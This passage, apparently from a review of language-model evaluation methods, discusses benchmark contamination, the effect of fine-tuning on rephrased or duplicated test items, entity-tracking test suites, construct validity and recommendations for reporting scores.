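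So for a closed model, nobody outside can confirm that Schuster and Linzen's condition holds, and a researcher can at best establish parts of it. Items written after the model's release rule out copies and paraphrases of those items. To look for a dependence on templates, Angulo and colleagues suggest the following procedure:

1. Before scoring anything, decide on changes that should not affect the right answers, such as new names, new nouns or an irrelevant clause.
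2. Score the model on the original and the changed items.
3. Report the difference, with its margin of error.

For example, "John owns a dog but he doesn't own a cat" could become "Priya, who works nights, owns a ferret but she doesn't own a canary". If accuracy falls by more than chance would explain, that is evidence that the model relied on the familiar version, but not proof, because the longer sentence may be harder. If accuracy stays the same, the model may have trained on so many variants that the changed items are familiar too. Angulo and colleagues accept "unknown" as an honest entry in a report for whatever remains unsettled.

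Hupkes and colleagues observe that experimenters who study people also have little control over what an adult has read or heard, and they suggest learning from how psychologists deal with this. However, a psychologist can safely assume that a volunteer has never come across the test sentences, which is not a safe assumption for a model trained on much of the public web.

### If developers train on everything

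Some people think there is little point in searching for out-of-domain tests. Spiesberger and colleagues discuss this objection to their own work, citing the AI researcher François Chollet, among others. On this view, developers no longer need models that generalize far beyond their training data, because they can add every common task to that data. They already produce many rephrased versions of training texts. If the resulting models are useful, their shallow generalization may not matter in practice.

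Spiesberger and colleagues accept that this is a legitimate aim, but argue that developers who pursue it should say so, because people usually interpret a test score on the assumption that training and test data are separate. They add that filling in the gaps between training examples, even perfectly, may not be the same as handling something new.

The aim changes what a score on a discourse suite can mean. If a developer deliberately trained a model on sentences about what people own and don't own, a high score shows that the training worked. That is useful to know, and someone who wants reliable summaries of insurance claims doesn't need to care how the model learned to keep track of a car the claimant never owned. But this user would learn more from testing the model on a random sample of real claims than on 512 sentences that two linguists wrote to distinguish one explanation from another.

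The score would also be weak evidence of how the model handles sentences that the developer did not think to include. Training on everything common leaves out rare sentences, and the sentences that best show whether a model has learned a rule or a pattern are often rare. An example is Karttunen's "Bill failed to prevent John from taking a picture".

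## What fine-tuning on similar examples does to a score

Schuster and Linzen expected models fine-tuned on similar examples to do much better on their suite. Nobody appears to have published results from fine-tuning a model on the suite itself, so the evidence for their prediction comes from other tests. Researchers have trained models on copies or paraphrases of those tests, or on closely related material, and measured how much the scores rose.

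### Four things a model can learn

If a model's score on a test goes up after fine-tuning on items from that test, the model may have learned the items, for example that a certain sentence about John comes before "The dog follows him wherever he goes". It may have learned the template, so that it can handle any sentence of the form "X owns a ... but doesn't own a ...". If the test asks questions, the model may have learned the answer format, such as replying with a single letter. Or it may have learned the ability the test is meant to measure.

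The score alone doesn't distinguish these cases. To tell them apart, a researcher can split the benchmark in half, fine-tune the model on one half or on duplicates of it, and then test the model on each half and on a control benchmark.

| What the model learned | Trained half | Other half | Control benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| The items | rises | stays flat | stays flat |
| The template | rises | rises | stays flat |
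| The answer format | rises | rises | rises only if it uses the same format |
| The ability | rises | rises | rises |

If the control uses the same answer format as the benchmark, a model that learned only the format looks like one that learned the ability being tested. The format matters less for the 2022 suite, because the researcher reads the model's probabilities instead of asking it for answers.

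### Rephrased test questions

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, showed how much fine-tuning on reworded test questions can raise a model's score. They had a strong language model rewrite each question until an automatic search for shared runs of words no longer matched it to the original. For example, "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" became "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day". They fine-tuned models on the rewritten questions and tested them on the originals. The table gives the results for models with 13 billion parameters.

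| Test | Before | After training on rephrased items | After training on the items themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 54.8% | 85.9% | 100% |
| GSM-8K (school mathematics) | 28.7% | 95.3% | 100% |
| HumanEval (short Python programs) | 36.0% | 81.1% | 100% |

These scores put the small models level with GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, which scored 67.0% on HumanEval.

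The gain was smaller when the training examples were less like the test items. On HumanEval, the model scored 81.1% after training on reworded Python solutions, 67.1% with solutions in five other programming languages, and 48.2% with solutions in C alone, which was still 12 points higher than before the training.

Yang and colleagues tested the models only on questions whose rewritten versions had been in the training data, which is the trained half of the design above. A model that gains 31 points across 57 subjects in this way has most likely learned the answers to those questions, but the experiment could not rule out a broader improvement.

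### Pronouns, trophies and suitcases

A second early case comes from a pronoun test, which is closer to a test of discourse entities. The Winograd Schema Challenge asks what "it" refers to in sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large". Each sentence has a twin in which one different word changes the answer. Replacing "large" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. The test is meant to measure common sense, and its creators tried to choose words that would not give the answer away.

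By 2021, models fine-tuned on Winogrande, a collection of more than 40,000 similar sentences, scored close to humans. *Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) examined where this progress came from. It gave credit only when a model got both twins right, the same idea as the strict score in the 2022 suite. It also tested models on sentences made unsolvable by deleting the trophy and the suitcase or by keeping only the clause "because it is too large". A model that still does better than chance on these sentences must be using accidental clues. Finally, it tested models without fine-tuning by comparing the probabilities they gave to "large" and "small" after "because the trophy is too".

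The table gives the share of twin pairs that one model, RoBERTa-large, got right.

| Condition | Winograd Schema Challenge | Winogrande |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |
| Fine-tuned, whole sentence | 79.4% | 58.5% |
| Fine-tuned, the two candidates deleted | 40.4% | 31.1% |
| Fine-tuned, only the clause with the pronoun | 33.9% | 22.3% |
| Not fine-tuned | 47.8% | 12.5% |

The original challenge evidently contained clues, since the model beat chance on both kinds of unsolvable sentence. Without fine-tuning, no model beat chance on Winogrande, which has fewer such clues. The 12.5% score is below 25% because a model that favors "large" for both the trophy and the suitcase gets half of the single sentences right and none of the pairs.

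Elazar and colleagues concluded that most of the apparent progress in common sense came from the training examples, loose scoring and clues in the data. Part of this conclusion is doubtful. ALBERT-xxlarge, the strongest model they tested without fine-tuning, got 57.6% of the pairs in the original challenge right, and 54.8% after they removed the sentences that other researchers had marked as easy. Scores on the unsolvable versions of that cleaned set were at most 34.4%, so the clues they had detected don't account for the whole score. The model may have seen some of the sentences in pretraining, though, as they suspected it had with the one about the trophy. They acknowledged that Winogrande's sentences can be unnatural ("I bought a steel property at the same time as my wooden property"), which might explain the chance scores there.

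### Searching Olmo 3's training data

In both of these cases the researchers knew what the models had been fine-tuned on. Spiesberger and colleagues first looked for similar examples that had reached a model without anyone intending it. They searched the data of Olmo 3, a recent model in the open OLMo family, for semantic duplicates of items from four benchmarks:

1. They took a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all of the later training data, about 260 gigabytes of text, and turned each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings.
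2. For each test item, they found the 0.1% of passages with the closest embeddings and picked 100 from each training dataset.
3. They asked Gemini 3 Flash, a model from Google, whether each passage was a semantic duplicate of the item, and had a stronger Gemini model check the pairs it flagged.

They labeled 190 pairs by hand to check the first judge. It marked at most 5.5% of the non-duplicate pairs as duplicates, but it missed up to 30% of the pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem. Their counts are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

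| Benchmark | Task | Found in Olmo 3's training data |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | simple Python programs | semantic duplicates of every problem |
| CodeForces | competition programming | semantic duplicates of 75.9% of problems |
| ZebraLogic | logic grid puzzles | exact copies of at least 49.5% of puzzles |
| MuSR | murder mysteries | no duplicates |

Olmo's developers included the exact copies of ZebraLogic by mistake and have since corrected the error. Olmo 3's score on that benchmark rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during the training stage that used the copies.

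One MBPP problem asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The matching training example asks for the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. If every 0 counts as +1 and every 1 as −1, the two problems are the same. In the string 10010, for example, the largest sum is 2, from the stretch "00". Duplicates like this one, which share a method but have different problem statements, were the most common type among those the researchers sorted, making up 63.2% for CodeForces and 42.9% for MBPP.

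Such pairs share few words, so developers' data-cleaning filters, most of which look for shared runs of words or characters, rarely catch them. Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced several published filters and ran them on the duplicates they had found. The most effective, a search for shared 50-character strings that OpenAI used for GPT-4, removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP duplicates. All the filters together removed 10.9% and 0.6%.

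Finding a semantic duplicate doesn't prove that it raised a score. A student who has learned to find the largest sum and recognizes that a question about 0s and 1s is the same problem has done something that a programming test should reward. Researchers have to train a model on duplicates to find out how they affect it.

### Training on half of a benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues applied the design with two halves and a control to three of the benchmarks, using the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 that its developers had tuned to follow instructions. They had Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model from Anthropic, write out the reasoning that leads to each answer, then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the questions and this reasoning.

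The mysteries in MuSR suit the experiment because a program builds each one from a tree of facts about two suspects' means, motives and opportunities. The researchers could generate a new story from the same tree, or from a tree with different facts about the innocent suspect. Either way, the answer and the reasoning needed to find it stayed the same.

| Benchmark and fine-tuning data | Trained half | Other half | Control |
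|---|---|---|---|
| **MuSR**: none | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| new story, same facts | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| new story, innocent suspect's facts changed | 87.5% | 87.9% | 29.8% |
| **ZebraLogic**: none | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| paraphrases | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| paraphrases with clues shuffled and categories replaced | 28.0% | 28.4% | 50.4% |
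| **MBPP**: none | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| new solutions in Python | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

On MuSR, training on any kind of duplicate raised the score by about 20 points on both halves, while the control's score stayed flat. The model did as well on mysteries it had never seen as on the trained ones, so it can't have been recalling answers. It had learned something about murder mysteries of this kind, and the researchers call this shallow generalization.

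Part of what the fine-tuned model learned was probably its teacher's way of working through a mystery. Opus 4.5, the stronger teacher, solves 91.6% of the mysteries itself. When GPT-4.1 mini, which solves 84.0%, wrote the reasoning, the fine-tuned model reached only 81% to 83%. With each teacher, it ended up a few points below the teacher's own score. A procedure for comparing two suspects could be useful well beyond MuSR, but the control could hardly have detected that wider benefit, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on it from the start.

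The researchers also fine-tuned the model on the passages in Olmo 3's data whose embeddings were closest to those of MuSR's items. The score hardly changed (65.3% and 68.6% in two versions), and they concluded that duplication matters but similarity of topic does not. The MuSR result supports this less than it seems to, because the model had not trained on anything very close to the test. The closest passages had a similarity of only about 0.4, and the researchers found nothing like a MuSR mystery among them.

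Training on similar examples doesn't always raise the score. On ZebraLogic, exact copies raised it on both halves, but paraphrases barely changed it, and the most heavily altered puzzles lowered it by nearly 9 points. The researchers tentatively suggest that the combined changes made the training examples too different from the test. These numbers are hard to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on exact copies of about half the puzzles, including many in the supposedly unseen half.

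Training on exact copies of half of MBPP raised the score on that half by 16.6 points and on the other half by 2.4, the pattern of a model that learns the specific items. Training on new solutions to the same problems raised the trained half by less, 8.7 points, and the other half by more, 7.2 points. It also raised the control, HumanEval, by 11.7 points. The control gained more than MBPP itself, so this isn't shallow generalization as the researchers define it. Both benchmarks test the writing of short Python functions, and practice with varied solutions may have made the model better at writing them. The margins of error are wide, however. If the runs are treated as independent, the 7.2-point gain on the unseen half of MBPP is about 1.5 standard errors, and the gain on the control is about 2.2.

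### A smaller dose

The fine-tuning data in these experiments consisted entirely of duplicates, whereas ordinary training data contains only a few. Spiesberger and colleagues used MBPP to estimate a realistic rate. About 40% of the closest 0.1% of passages were real duplicates, or about 4 in every 10,000 training examples for each test item.

They then took three models that had received only pretraining and fine-tuned each on 10,000 ordinary examples. In one version of the data, they replaced 500 of the examples with semantic duplicates of MuSR mysteries, four for each of the 125 mysteries in the trained half. In another, they replaced the 500 with four exact copies of each mystery. The table gives accuracy on MuSR after ten passes through the data.

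| Model | Half of MuSR | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | trained | 52.5% | 69.4% | 75.5% |
| | other | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | trained | 60.4% | 73.6% | 99.2% |
| | other | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | trained | 62.3% | 77.6% | 100.0% |
| | other | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Fine-tuning on semantic duplicates raised the score on the unseen half by a statistically significant 10 to 11 points in all three models. After fine-tuning on exact copies, both Qwen models got almost every trained mystery right, but only 66% and 75% of the others. Comparing the two halves shows that much of their success on the trained half was memorization.

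The gain for Olmo 3 is less certain than the other two. After five passes, the models trained with and without semantic duplicates scored equally well on the unseen half. Part of the later gap arose because the model trained without duplicates fell from 57.4% to 51.0%.

It is also uncertain how "realistic" the 5% rate is. It comes from simple Python problems, which are common on the web, but the researchers applied it to murder mysteries, for which they had found no duplicates. An appendix to their paper gives a typical MBPP item between ten and a hundred or so duplicates among some 350 million passages, or less than one in a million. That count may include only the passages they checked, but the two figures are far apart. The experiment shows what happens if 5% of a fine-tuning set consists of duplicates of one benchmark, but it is less clear how often that happens by accident.

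Spiesberger and colleagues list further limits. They lacked the resources to search all of the pretraining data, and Olmo 3 may not be typical of commercial models, whose developers often produce reworded training text on purpose. In the half-benchmark experiments they used LoRA, which takes less compute than full fine-tuning because it adjusts only a small set of added numbers. Full fine-tuning may have larger or smaller effects. They also warn that their results do not debunk language models, and they consider the benchmark gains real but partly shallow.

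### Fine-tuning as a diagnosis

A gain after fine-tuning can be a reason to distrust a score, but it can also show researchers why a model failed. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) proposes a method for models that do well on an ordinary test and badly on a harder "challenge" test. Researchers fine-tune the model on a small number of challenge examples, then measure both scores again.

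| After fine-tuning | Likely explanation | Where it happened |
|---|---|---|
| The challenge score recovers and the ordinary score holds. | The original training data lacked variety. | Irrelevant phrases added to a sentence |
| Neither score changes. | The model has trouble learning what the challenge requires. | Spelling errors; very long first sentences |
| The ordinary score falls. | The two tests conflict, or the challenge rewards a narrow rule. | Number problems; distracting sentences in a reading test |

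Most of Liu and colleagues' examples came from a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Models at that time tended to answer "contradiction" whenever the second sentence contained a negative word. Other researchers had exposed this habit by adding "and false is not true" to the second sentence, which doesn't change the right answer. After training on only 100 of these altered examples, one of the two models Liu and colleagues tested recovered more than 90% of the accuracy it had lost, and its ordinary score did not drop. The model needed very little training to overcome what had looked like a problem with negation.

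A quick recovery can mislead, as it did on the number problems. The same model also needed only 100 examples to close the whole gap on these, which is too few to expect a model to learn arithmetic. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules solved over 80% of the test. In 35% of the examples, the second sentence contained "more than" or "less than", and the right answer for 95% of those was "neutral". The model had probably learned such rules, and its ordinary score fell because they don't hold elsewhere.

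A researcher could apply the method to a current open model that does badly on the 2022 suite. Items from four of the 16 base contexts would give 128 training comparisons and leave 384 for testing, and a broad test such as LAMBADA could serve as the ordinary score. If the suite score recovered quickly and the LAMBADA score held, the model would have needed little extra training. This would not show whether the model had learned the suite's templates or something more general, so the researcher would also need to test it on items of another kind, such as the LIEDER sentences with two dogs.

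### T5 and the boxes

Kim and Schuster's fine-tuning of T5 on boxes scenarios is the experiment closest to the one the 2022 warning describes. T5 was almost perfect when the training and test data had the same format, but its accuracy fell as the two became less similar, and it fell most when both the wording and the number of operations were new. So T5 had learned more than the training items, but what it learned still depended on how the training sentences were phrased.

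The near-perfect score is a large gain for a small model, since the version of T5 they used has about 250 million parameters. Kim and colleagues later tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the boxes, giving it only worked examples in the prompt. It answered correctly for 43.7% of the boxes affected by two operations and 31.2% of those affected by three. A reader who saw only the scores would conclude that the smaller model was much better at tracking entities.

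As a control, Kim and Schuster trained a copy of T5 from random weights on the same scenarios. It learned very little and answered almost every time that the box was empty. The fine-tuning examples were therefore not enough without pretraining, but it is not clear what pretraining contributed. The pretrained T5 may already have had part of the ability to track entities, or it may simply have known what English words like "into" and "remove" mean.

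### Fine-tuning on arithmetic

The training data in all of these experiments resembled the test. If a model improves after training on something quite different, it can't have learned the test's template from that training, and the gain is more likely to reflect an ability it already had. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 7B with two versions fine-tuned only on arithmetic. The models did a simple form of the boxes task in which nothing moves. They read descriptions such as "The apple is in Box F" and were asked what one of seven boxes contains. Llama 7B got 66% right, and both arithmetic versions got 82%.

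To find out what had changed, the researchers first looked for the parts of Llama 7B that do the task. They found 72 attention heads that together matched the whole model's accuracy when the other heads were disabled. These heads locate the right box's description in the text and then retrieve the object from that position.

The same 72 heads in the arithmetic versions gave 72% and 73% accuracy, close to 90% of what the complete models achieved. Randomly chosen heads gave about 1%. The arithmetic versions used more heads, about 175 in total, but the additional heads did the same jobs. The researchers also took the output of the arithmetic versions' object-fetching heads and copied it into the original Llama 7B. This alone raised Llama 7B to the arithmetic versions' accuracy.

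Prakash and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had strengthened a mechanism that Llama 7B already had. Their evidence is stronger than a rise in scores alone because it shows where the gain came from. But they studied only three fine-tuned models on one task, in which the boxes' contents never changed. On the full task, where objects move, Kim and colleagues found no consistent benefit from extra training on mathematics.

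Strengthening an existing mechanism doesn't always improve the model, either. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* describes a tendency to drop a removed object everywhere in the text, and fine-tuning on the standard boxes task would reinforce it. The fine-tuning might then raise the score while making the failure with the two pills worse.

### Learning an ability and already having it

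If a gain after fine-tuning extends to items that the model could not have answered from memory or by template, it shows that the model can learn the ability. For discourse entities, those items need new wording and constructions that were not in the training data, and the comparison needs a control benchmark on which the model has room to improve. T5 met part of this standard, since it handled new objects and, less well, new wording. Olmo 3 did not appear to meet it on MuSR, though the control was weak.

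Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so a score measured afterwards describes the new version. Even a high score doesn't show whether the original model could already do the task or only learned it during fine-tuning. Schuster and Linzen wanted to know what GPT-2 and GPT-3 had learned about entities from ordinary text, and a perfect score from a fine-tuned GPT-3 would not have answered that question.

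The amount of training a model needed roughly indicates where its ability came from. If ten examples are enough, they probably showed the model what the test requires, and it already had most of the ability. The training set for T5 contained 990 scenarios with 91 questions each, so it may have included as many as 90,000 questions, which is enough to teach a model a good deal it couldn't do before. Elazar and colleagues saw both patterns in their models. One, ALBERT, improved suddenly after 500 examples, and they suggested that it may have already known the relevant facts and learned how to reason with them. Beyond about 2,000 examples, its score rose slowly.

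They also argued that a training set can't teach common sense in general, because there are too many facts to cover. A model that learns from one example that steel is hard has learned nothing about styrofoam. This argument is weaker for discourse entities. The rules for "not", "want" and "fail to" are few compared with the facts about materials, and a few hundred good examples might teach them. A gain after fine-tuning could therefore more easily reflect real learning on the 2022 suite than on a test of common sense. Finding out would require testing constructions that the training examples left out.

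Schuster and Linzen's prediction of much higher scores is plausible. Fine-tuning a model on the right continuations would lower their surprisal after those contexts, which is what the suite measures. The 512 comparisons also come from a small number of sentence frames, as do the boxes scenarios, which T5 mastered. The size of the gain is less certain, because training on altered puzzles brought no gain in the ZebraLogic results.

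Fine-tuning only on the ordinary items could also teach a model to favor whichever noun the affirmative clause contains. That shortcut would raise its score on those items but could push it below chance on the mirror-image ones.

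## How to report what a score shows

If fine-tuning raised a model's score on the ordinary items of the 2022 suite and lowered it on the mirror-image ones, the overall score might hardly change. Readers who saw only the overall score would miss both effects. How much they can learn from a score depends on what researchers report with it, beginning with what the test measures.

### Whether a test measures what its name says

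Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. The term comes from psychology, where a "construct" is something nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or anxiety. An arithmetic test in difficult English would have low construct validity, since some people would fail it because of the English.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how builders of language-model benchmarks deal with this problem. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts contained "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model". GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened out most of these. Twenty-nine experts then read the remaining 522 and reviewed the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

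| What the paper contained | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| A definition of the ability tested | 78.2% |
| Evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| A comparison with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| A comparison with people | 32.4% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Error estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The percentages are approximate. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The search also missed tests that companies released without peer review, and would miss a targeted suite not described as a benchmark.

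Bean and colleagues made eight recommendations, each with a checklist. The table applies them to the 2022 suite.

| Recommendation | How the 2022 suite does |
|---|---|
| Define the ability | Well, since linguistic theory defines the four contrasts. "Entity tracking" is a looser label that also covers the boxes task. |
| Measure only that ability | Mostly well. Models need no instructions or answer format, but Experiment 1 allows a shortcut. |
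| Choose representative items | Weakly. Each experiment has 16 base contexts, all short, though Experiment 2 covers every order. |
| Explain any reuse of old data | Not applicable, because the items were new. |
| Prepare for contamination | Partly. Schuster and Linzen warned about fine-tuning, but all the items are public. |
| Use statistics | Well. They tested scores against chance. |
| Analyze the errors | Well. They compared models' errors with people's and looked for fixed favorite nouns. |
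| Justify the test's validity | Partly. People judged the items, but the suite has no long or natural texts. |

A test can be valid for a narrow claim but not for a wider one. Bean and colleagues judged GSM-8K, a set of maths problems, to be generally valid for school mathematics, but wanted more clarity when people use it to make claims about logical reasoning. Likewise, the 2022 suite is a good test of whether a model responds to four kinds of contrast in short English texts, but a much weaker test of "discourse understanding".

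### Results item by item

An average can mislead even when the test is valid. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. It was wrong about 34.5% of darker-skinned women and only 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

The same can happen on a discourse suite. A model that got every item right on three contrasts of Experiment 1 and half of the "know" and "doubt" items would average 87.5%. Dropping the "know" and "doubt" contrast would raise its score to 100% without any change in the model.

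Burnell and colleagues recommend breaking scores down by the features that might affect them, and publishing the result for every item so that others can try different breakdowns. They cite a 2018 analysis that found only 4% of papers at top AI venues reported their results in full. Research on discourse entities has already benefited from such sharing. Kim and Schuster could reanalyze the beaker probe because Belinda Li gave them its outputs, and Zhu and Frank found the models' preference for recent nouns in the public 2022 data.

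Breaking a score down into small groups of items can produce differences by chance. If a researcher splits Experiment 2 into its eight combinations of contrast and item type and tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 34%, assuming the tests are independent. Burnell and colleagues advise choosing the important features in advance where possible and correcting for the number of comparisons.

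### Comparing a model with people

*Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (Ivanova, 2023; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025) gives 14 pieces of advice on testing the cognitive abilities of language models. One is to try the exact items and wording on people, because researchers often assume without evidence that people would do well. Another is to test people and models under similar conditions. If people need instructions, the model should get them too, and if people do well without practice, so should a model that researchers call human-level.

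Guidance from government institutes gives more freedom. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is written for outside evaluators. It requires every model's answers to be scored the same way but allows different prompts for different models when the aim is to find out what each can do. A poorly suited prompt reveals little about a model's abilities.

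Researchers may reasonably look for the prompt that works best if they want to show that a model *can* recognize what a sentence introduces. To show that it does so as well as people, they should either test the model and people under the same conditions or explain the difference in conditions.

Systems with the same score can also make different errors. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that screened for breast cancer better overall than six radiologists but missed several cancers that all six had found.

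### Official guidance

The most relevant American guidance is a draft from the standards agency NIST, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2), released on 30 January 2026. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, called the practices preliminary and asked for comments by 31 March. NIST does not appear to have published a final version, and the International Network, a group of institutes from nine countries and the European Union, still linked to the draft in July.

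The International Network asks evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring and to acknowledge what they leave out, but its document does not cover how to interpret results. The NIST draft has a part on analysis and reporting. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), this part covers statistical uncertainty, data sharing and how to qualify claims, and advises evaluators to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results".

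The Princeton researchers thought the draft should also require repeated runs. A system that succeeds 70% of the time may fail the same tasks on every run or different ones each time, and a single run can't show which. Repeated runs matter for a discourse suite if the model writes its answers, but much less if researchers read the probabilities of fixed sentences, which should be practically the same on every run.

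### What a report on a discourse suite should state

1. **The contrasts and the language.** "Negation and 'want to' in English" is better than "discourse". Bean and colleagues and the International Network both ask for the scope and for what it excludes.
2. **Human results on the same items**, with the conditions under which people worked, as Ivanova advises.
3. **Results for each condition and a strict score.** Burnell and colleagues supply the case for breakdowns and for publishing every item's result. The strict score comes from Schuster and Linzen.
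4. **How the researchers obtained the answers.** They might have read probabilities or asked questions, and they should give the exact prompt. Ivanova adds the date of the test, since a company may change its model without notice.
5. **What anyone knows about the model's exposure to similar examples**, including fine-tuning. Ivanova puts this first among the 14 points. Angulo and colleagues accept "unknown" as an answer.
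6. **The score on a control benchmark**, which Spiesberger and colleagues recommend. Ivanova gives a similar reason for using several tests: doing well on 20 varied reasoning tasks is better evidence of reasoning than doing well on one.
7. **The claim that the evidence does not support.** This is the most specific way to follow NIST's advice to qualify claims.

Ivanova suggests that basic research on cognitive abilities should favor open models, because outsiders can't fully check what data a closed model was trained on, but that researchers can still test closed models to answer practical questions about performance and safety.

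### One score, three claims

Suppose an open model, M, gets 502 of 512 comparisons right, or 98%, in a suite like Experiment 2. All figures in this example are invented. M's ten mistakes fall in nine different sets, so it gets every comparison right in 119 of the 128 sets, or 93%. Eight of the mistakes are on the 64 mirror-image "want to" items, where it scores 87.5%. People score 97% on the same 512 comparisons.

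As a control, the researchers use LIEDER's comparison between a text with one dog and a text with two. M gets 9 of 16 items right, which is close to chance. Nobody fine-tuned M on similar examples. A search of its training data found no copies of the suite, but the search would have missed paraphrases.

The claim "M has reached human-level understanding of discourse" would be too strong. The suite covers four contrasts in short texts, so even a perfect score could not support this claim, and M's trouble with items involving two dogs is evidence against it.

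It would be too weak to claim that M has only learned word patterns and that its score is no evidence of whether it can recognize discourse entities. A model that always favored one noun, or the most recent noun, or the noun in the affirmative clause would score 50%, so none of these rules explains M's results. Saying that M has only learned word patterns is also a claim about how M works, which the researchers did not examine.

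An accurate version takes longer:

> M gave the more suitable continuation the higher probability in 98% of 512 comparisons on short English texts that mention two things and introduce only one of them. It was right in all four orders for 93% of the sets. People chose the suitable continuation in 97% of the same comparisons. M did worst on one type of "want to" item (87.5%). We found no copies of the suite in its training data but did not search for paraphrases. M was close to chance on a related test with two things of the same kind. These results do not show that M can follow entities through longer texts or in other languages.

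The 98% is exact for these 512 comparisons but only an estimate for other sentences of the same kind. Another NIST publication, AI 800-3, separates "benchmark accuracy" on a fixed set of questions from "generalized accuracy" on the wider population of similar questions, according to the trade publication Executive Gov. If similarities among the items made the 512 comparisons only as informative as about 125 independent ones, a 95% interval for M's generalized accuracy would run from roughly 94% to 99%.

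An abstract can give the main result and its main limit in one sentence: "M scored about as high as people on 512 English comparisons that test whether a model recognizes when a sentence introduces something, but scored close to chance when a text introduced two things of the same kind." If the researchers had fine-tuned M on similar examples, the sentence would have to begin "After fine-tuning on similar examples, M ...".

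### Two published claims

Zhu and Frank conclude in the LIEDER abstract that models have "yet to reach human-level language understanding abilities". Drożdż and Heilbron state in the title of their 2026 story study that entity tracking "exceeds human performance in naturalistic narratives". The table compares what the two papers report with the list above.

| | LIEDER | The story study |
|---|---|---|
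| Scope | Who owns a dog, mainly with negation; English | Where moved objects end up; English |
| People | 80 raters, using a scale from 1 to 7 | 48 readers, with 40 seconds per story |
| Breakdown | 15 separate comparisons | Five levels of complexity for models, four for people |
| Models' answers | Probabilities | Probabilities and written answers |
| Similar examples | New sentences based on the 2022 suite's design | New stories from templates, with invented words as a check |

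Zhu and Frank's reasoning is valid, since failing at something people can do is enough to show that a model is not at the human level in every respect. But people's ratings went in the expected direction on only 75% of items in the crucial comparison. The seven models were also not the newest of 2024, and a reader in late 2026 could easily take "have yet to reach" to describe current models. A narrower claim would be that six of seven models available in 2024 were no better than chance at preferring "the dog" after one dog to "the dog" after two.

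The title of the story study is true of the experiment. Drożdż and Heilbron excluded people who scored below 50%, which raised the human average and made their claim harder to support, but the time limit made it easier to support. They set the limit to test ordinary comprehension, and it also left people little chance to take notes or consult a language model.

"Human performance" therefore means the performance of people reading quickly, and people who could reread the story might well have done better. "Naturalistic" is also too strong a word for stories that a program assembled from 6 names, 12 objects and 4 locations. A more exact title, based on details the paper itself reports, would be "Large language models locate moved objects in short English stories better than people do under time pressure".

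### When a score travels without its caveats

Careful reporting helps only if people repeat it, and a common objection is that they repeat only the score. The blog post *The Missing Metadata in Most Language-Model Claims* says that the public record usually "preserves the conclusion and discards the conditions". Schuster and Linzen's warning is especially easy to miss because it is in the ethics statement at the end of their paper.

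Nobody appears to have counted how often caveats disappear, but there are examples. Bowman found papers that cited a 2017 result as if it still described current systems. A caveat can also get lost within one paper. Zhu and Frank write in their introduction that models, unlike humans, are strongly sensitive to how far back an entity was mentioned, but they report in their results that people also preferred the more recent mention on more than half of the items. Both statements can be true if the human preference is weaker, but someone who read only the introduction would probably conclude that people had no such preference.

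Warnings can also fail to keep flaws out of a test. Ivanova reports that the Winograd Schema Challenge's creators cautioned in 2012 against items that simple word associations could solve, such as a "racecar" that goes "fast", but more than 10% of their own items later turned out to have such solutions. So test publishers need to build their warnings into the test where they can.

People who build a test suite can help others report its scores accurately. They can give the suite a narrow name and write a scoring program that prints the strict score, the human score and the results for each contrast next to the average. They can include a sentence for others to copy, with a blank for the model's exposure to similar examples. They can also keep some items private, so that they can detect training on the public items from a sudden gap between the public and private scores. Bean and colleagues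 suggest publishing their checklist as an appendix, with a reason for every entry skipped.

Burnell and colleagues propose that reviewers ask for breakdowns of scores, that conferences relax their page limits, and that funding agencies require the release of item-level results. They also suggest giving each set of results its own identifier, so that researchers get credit when others use it. Citing the results directly would make it easier for readers to find out how the test was run.

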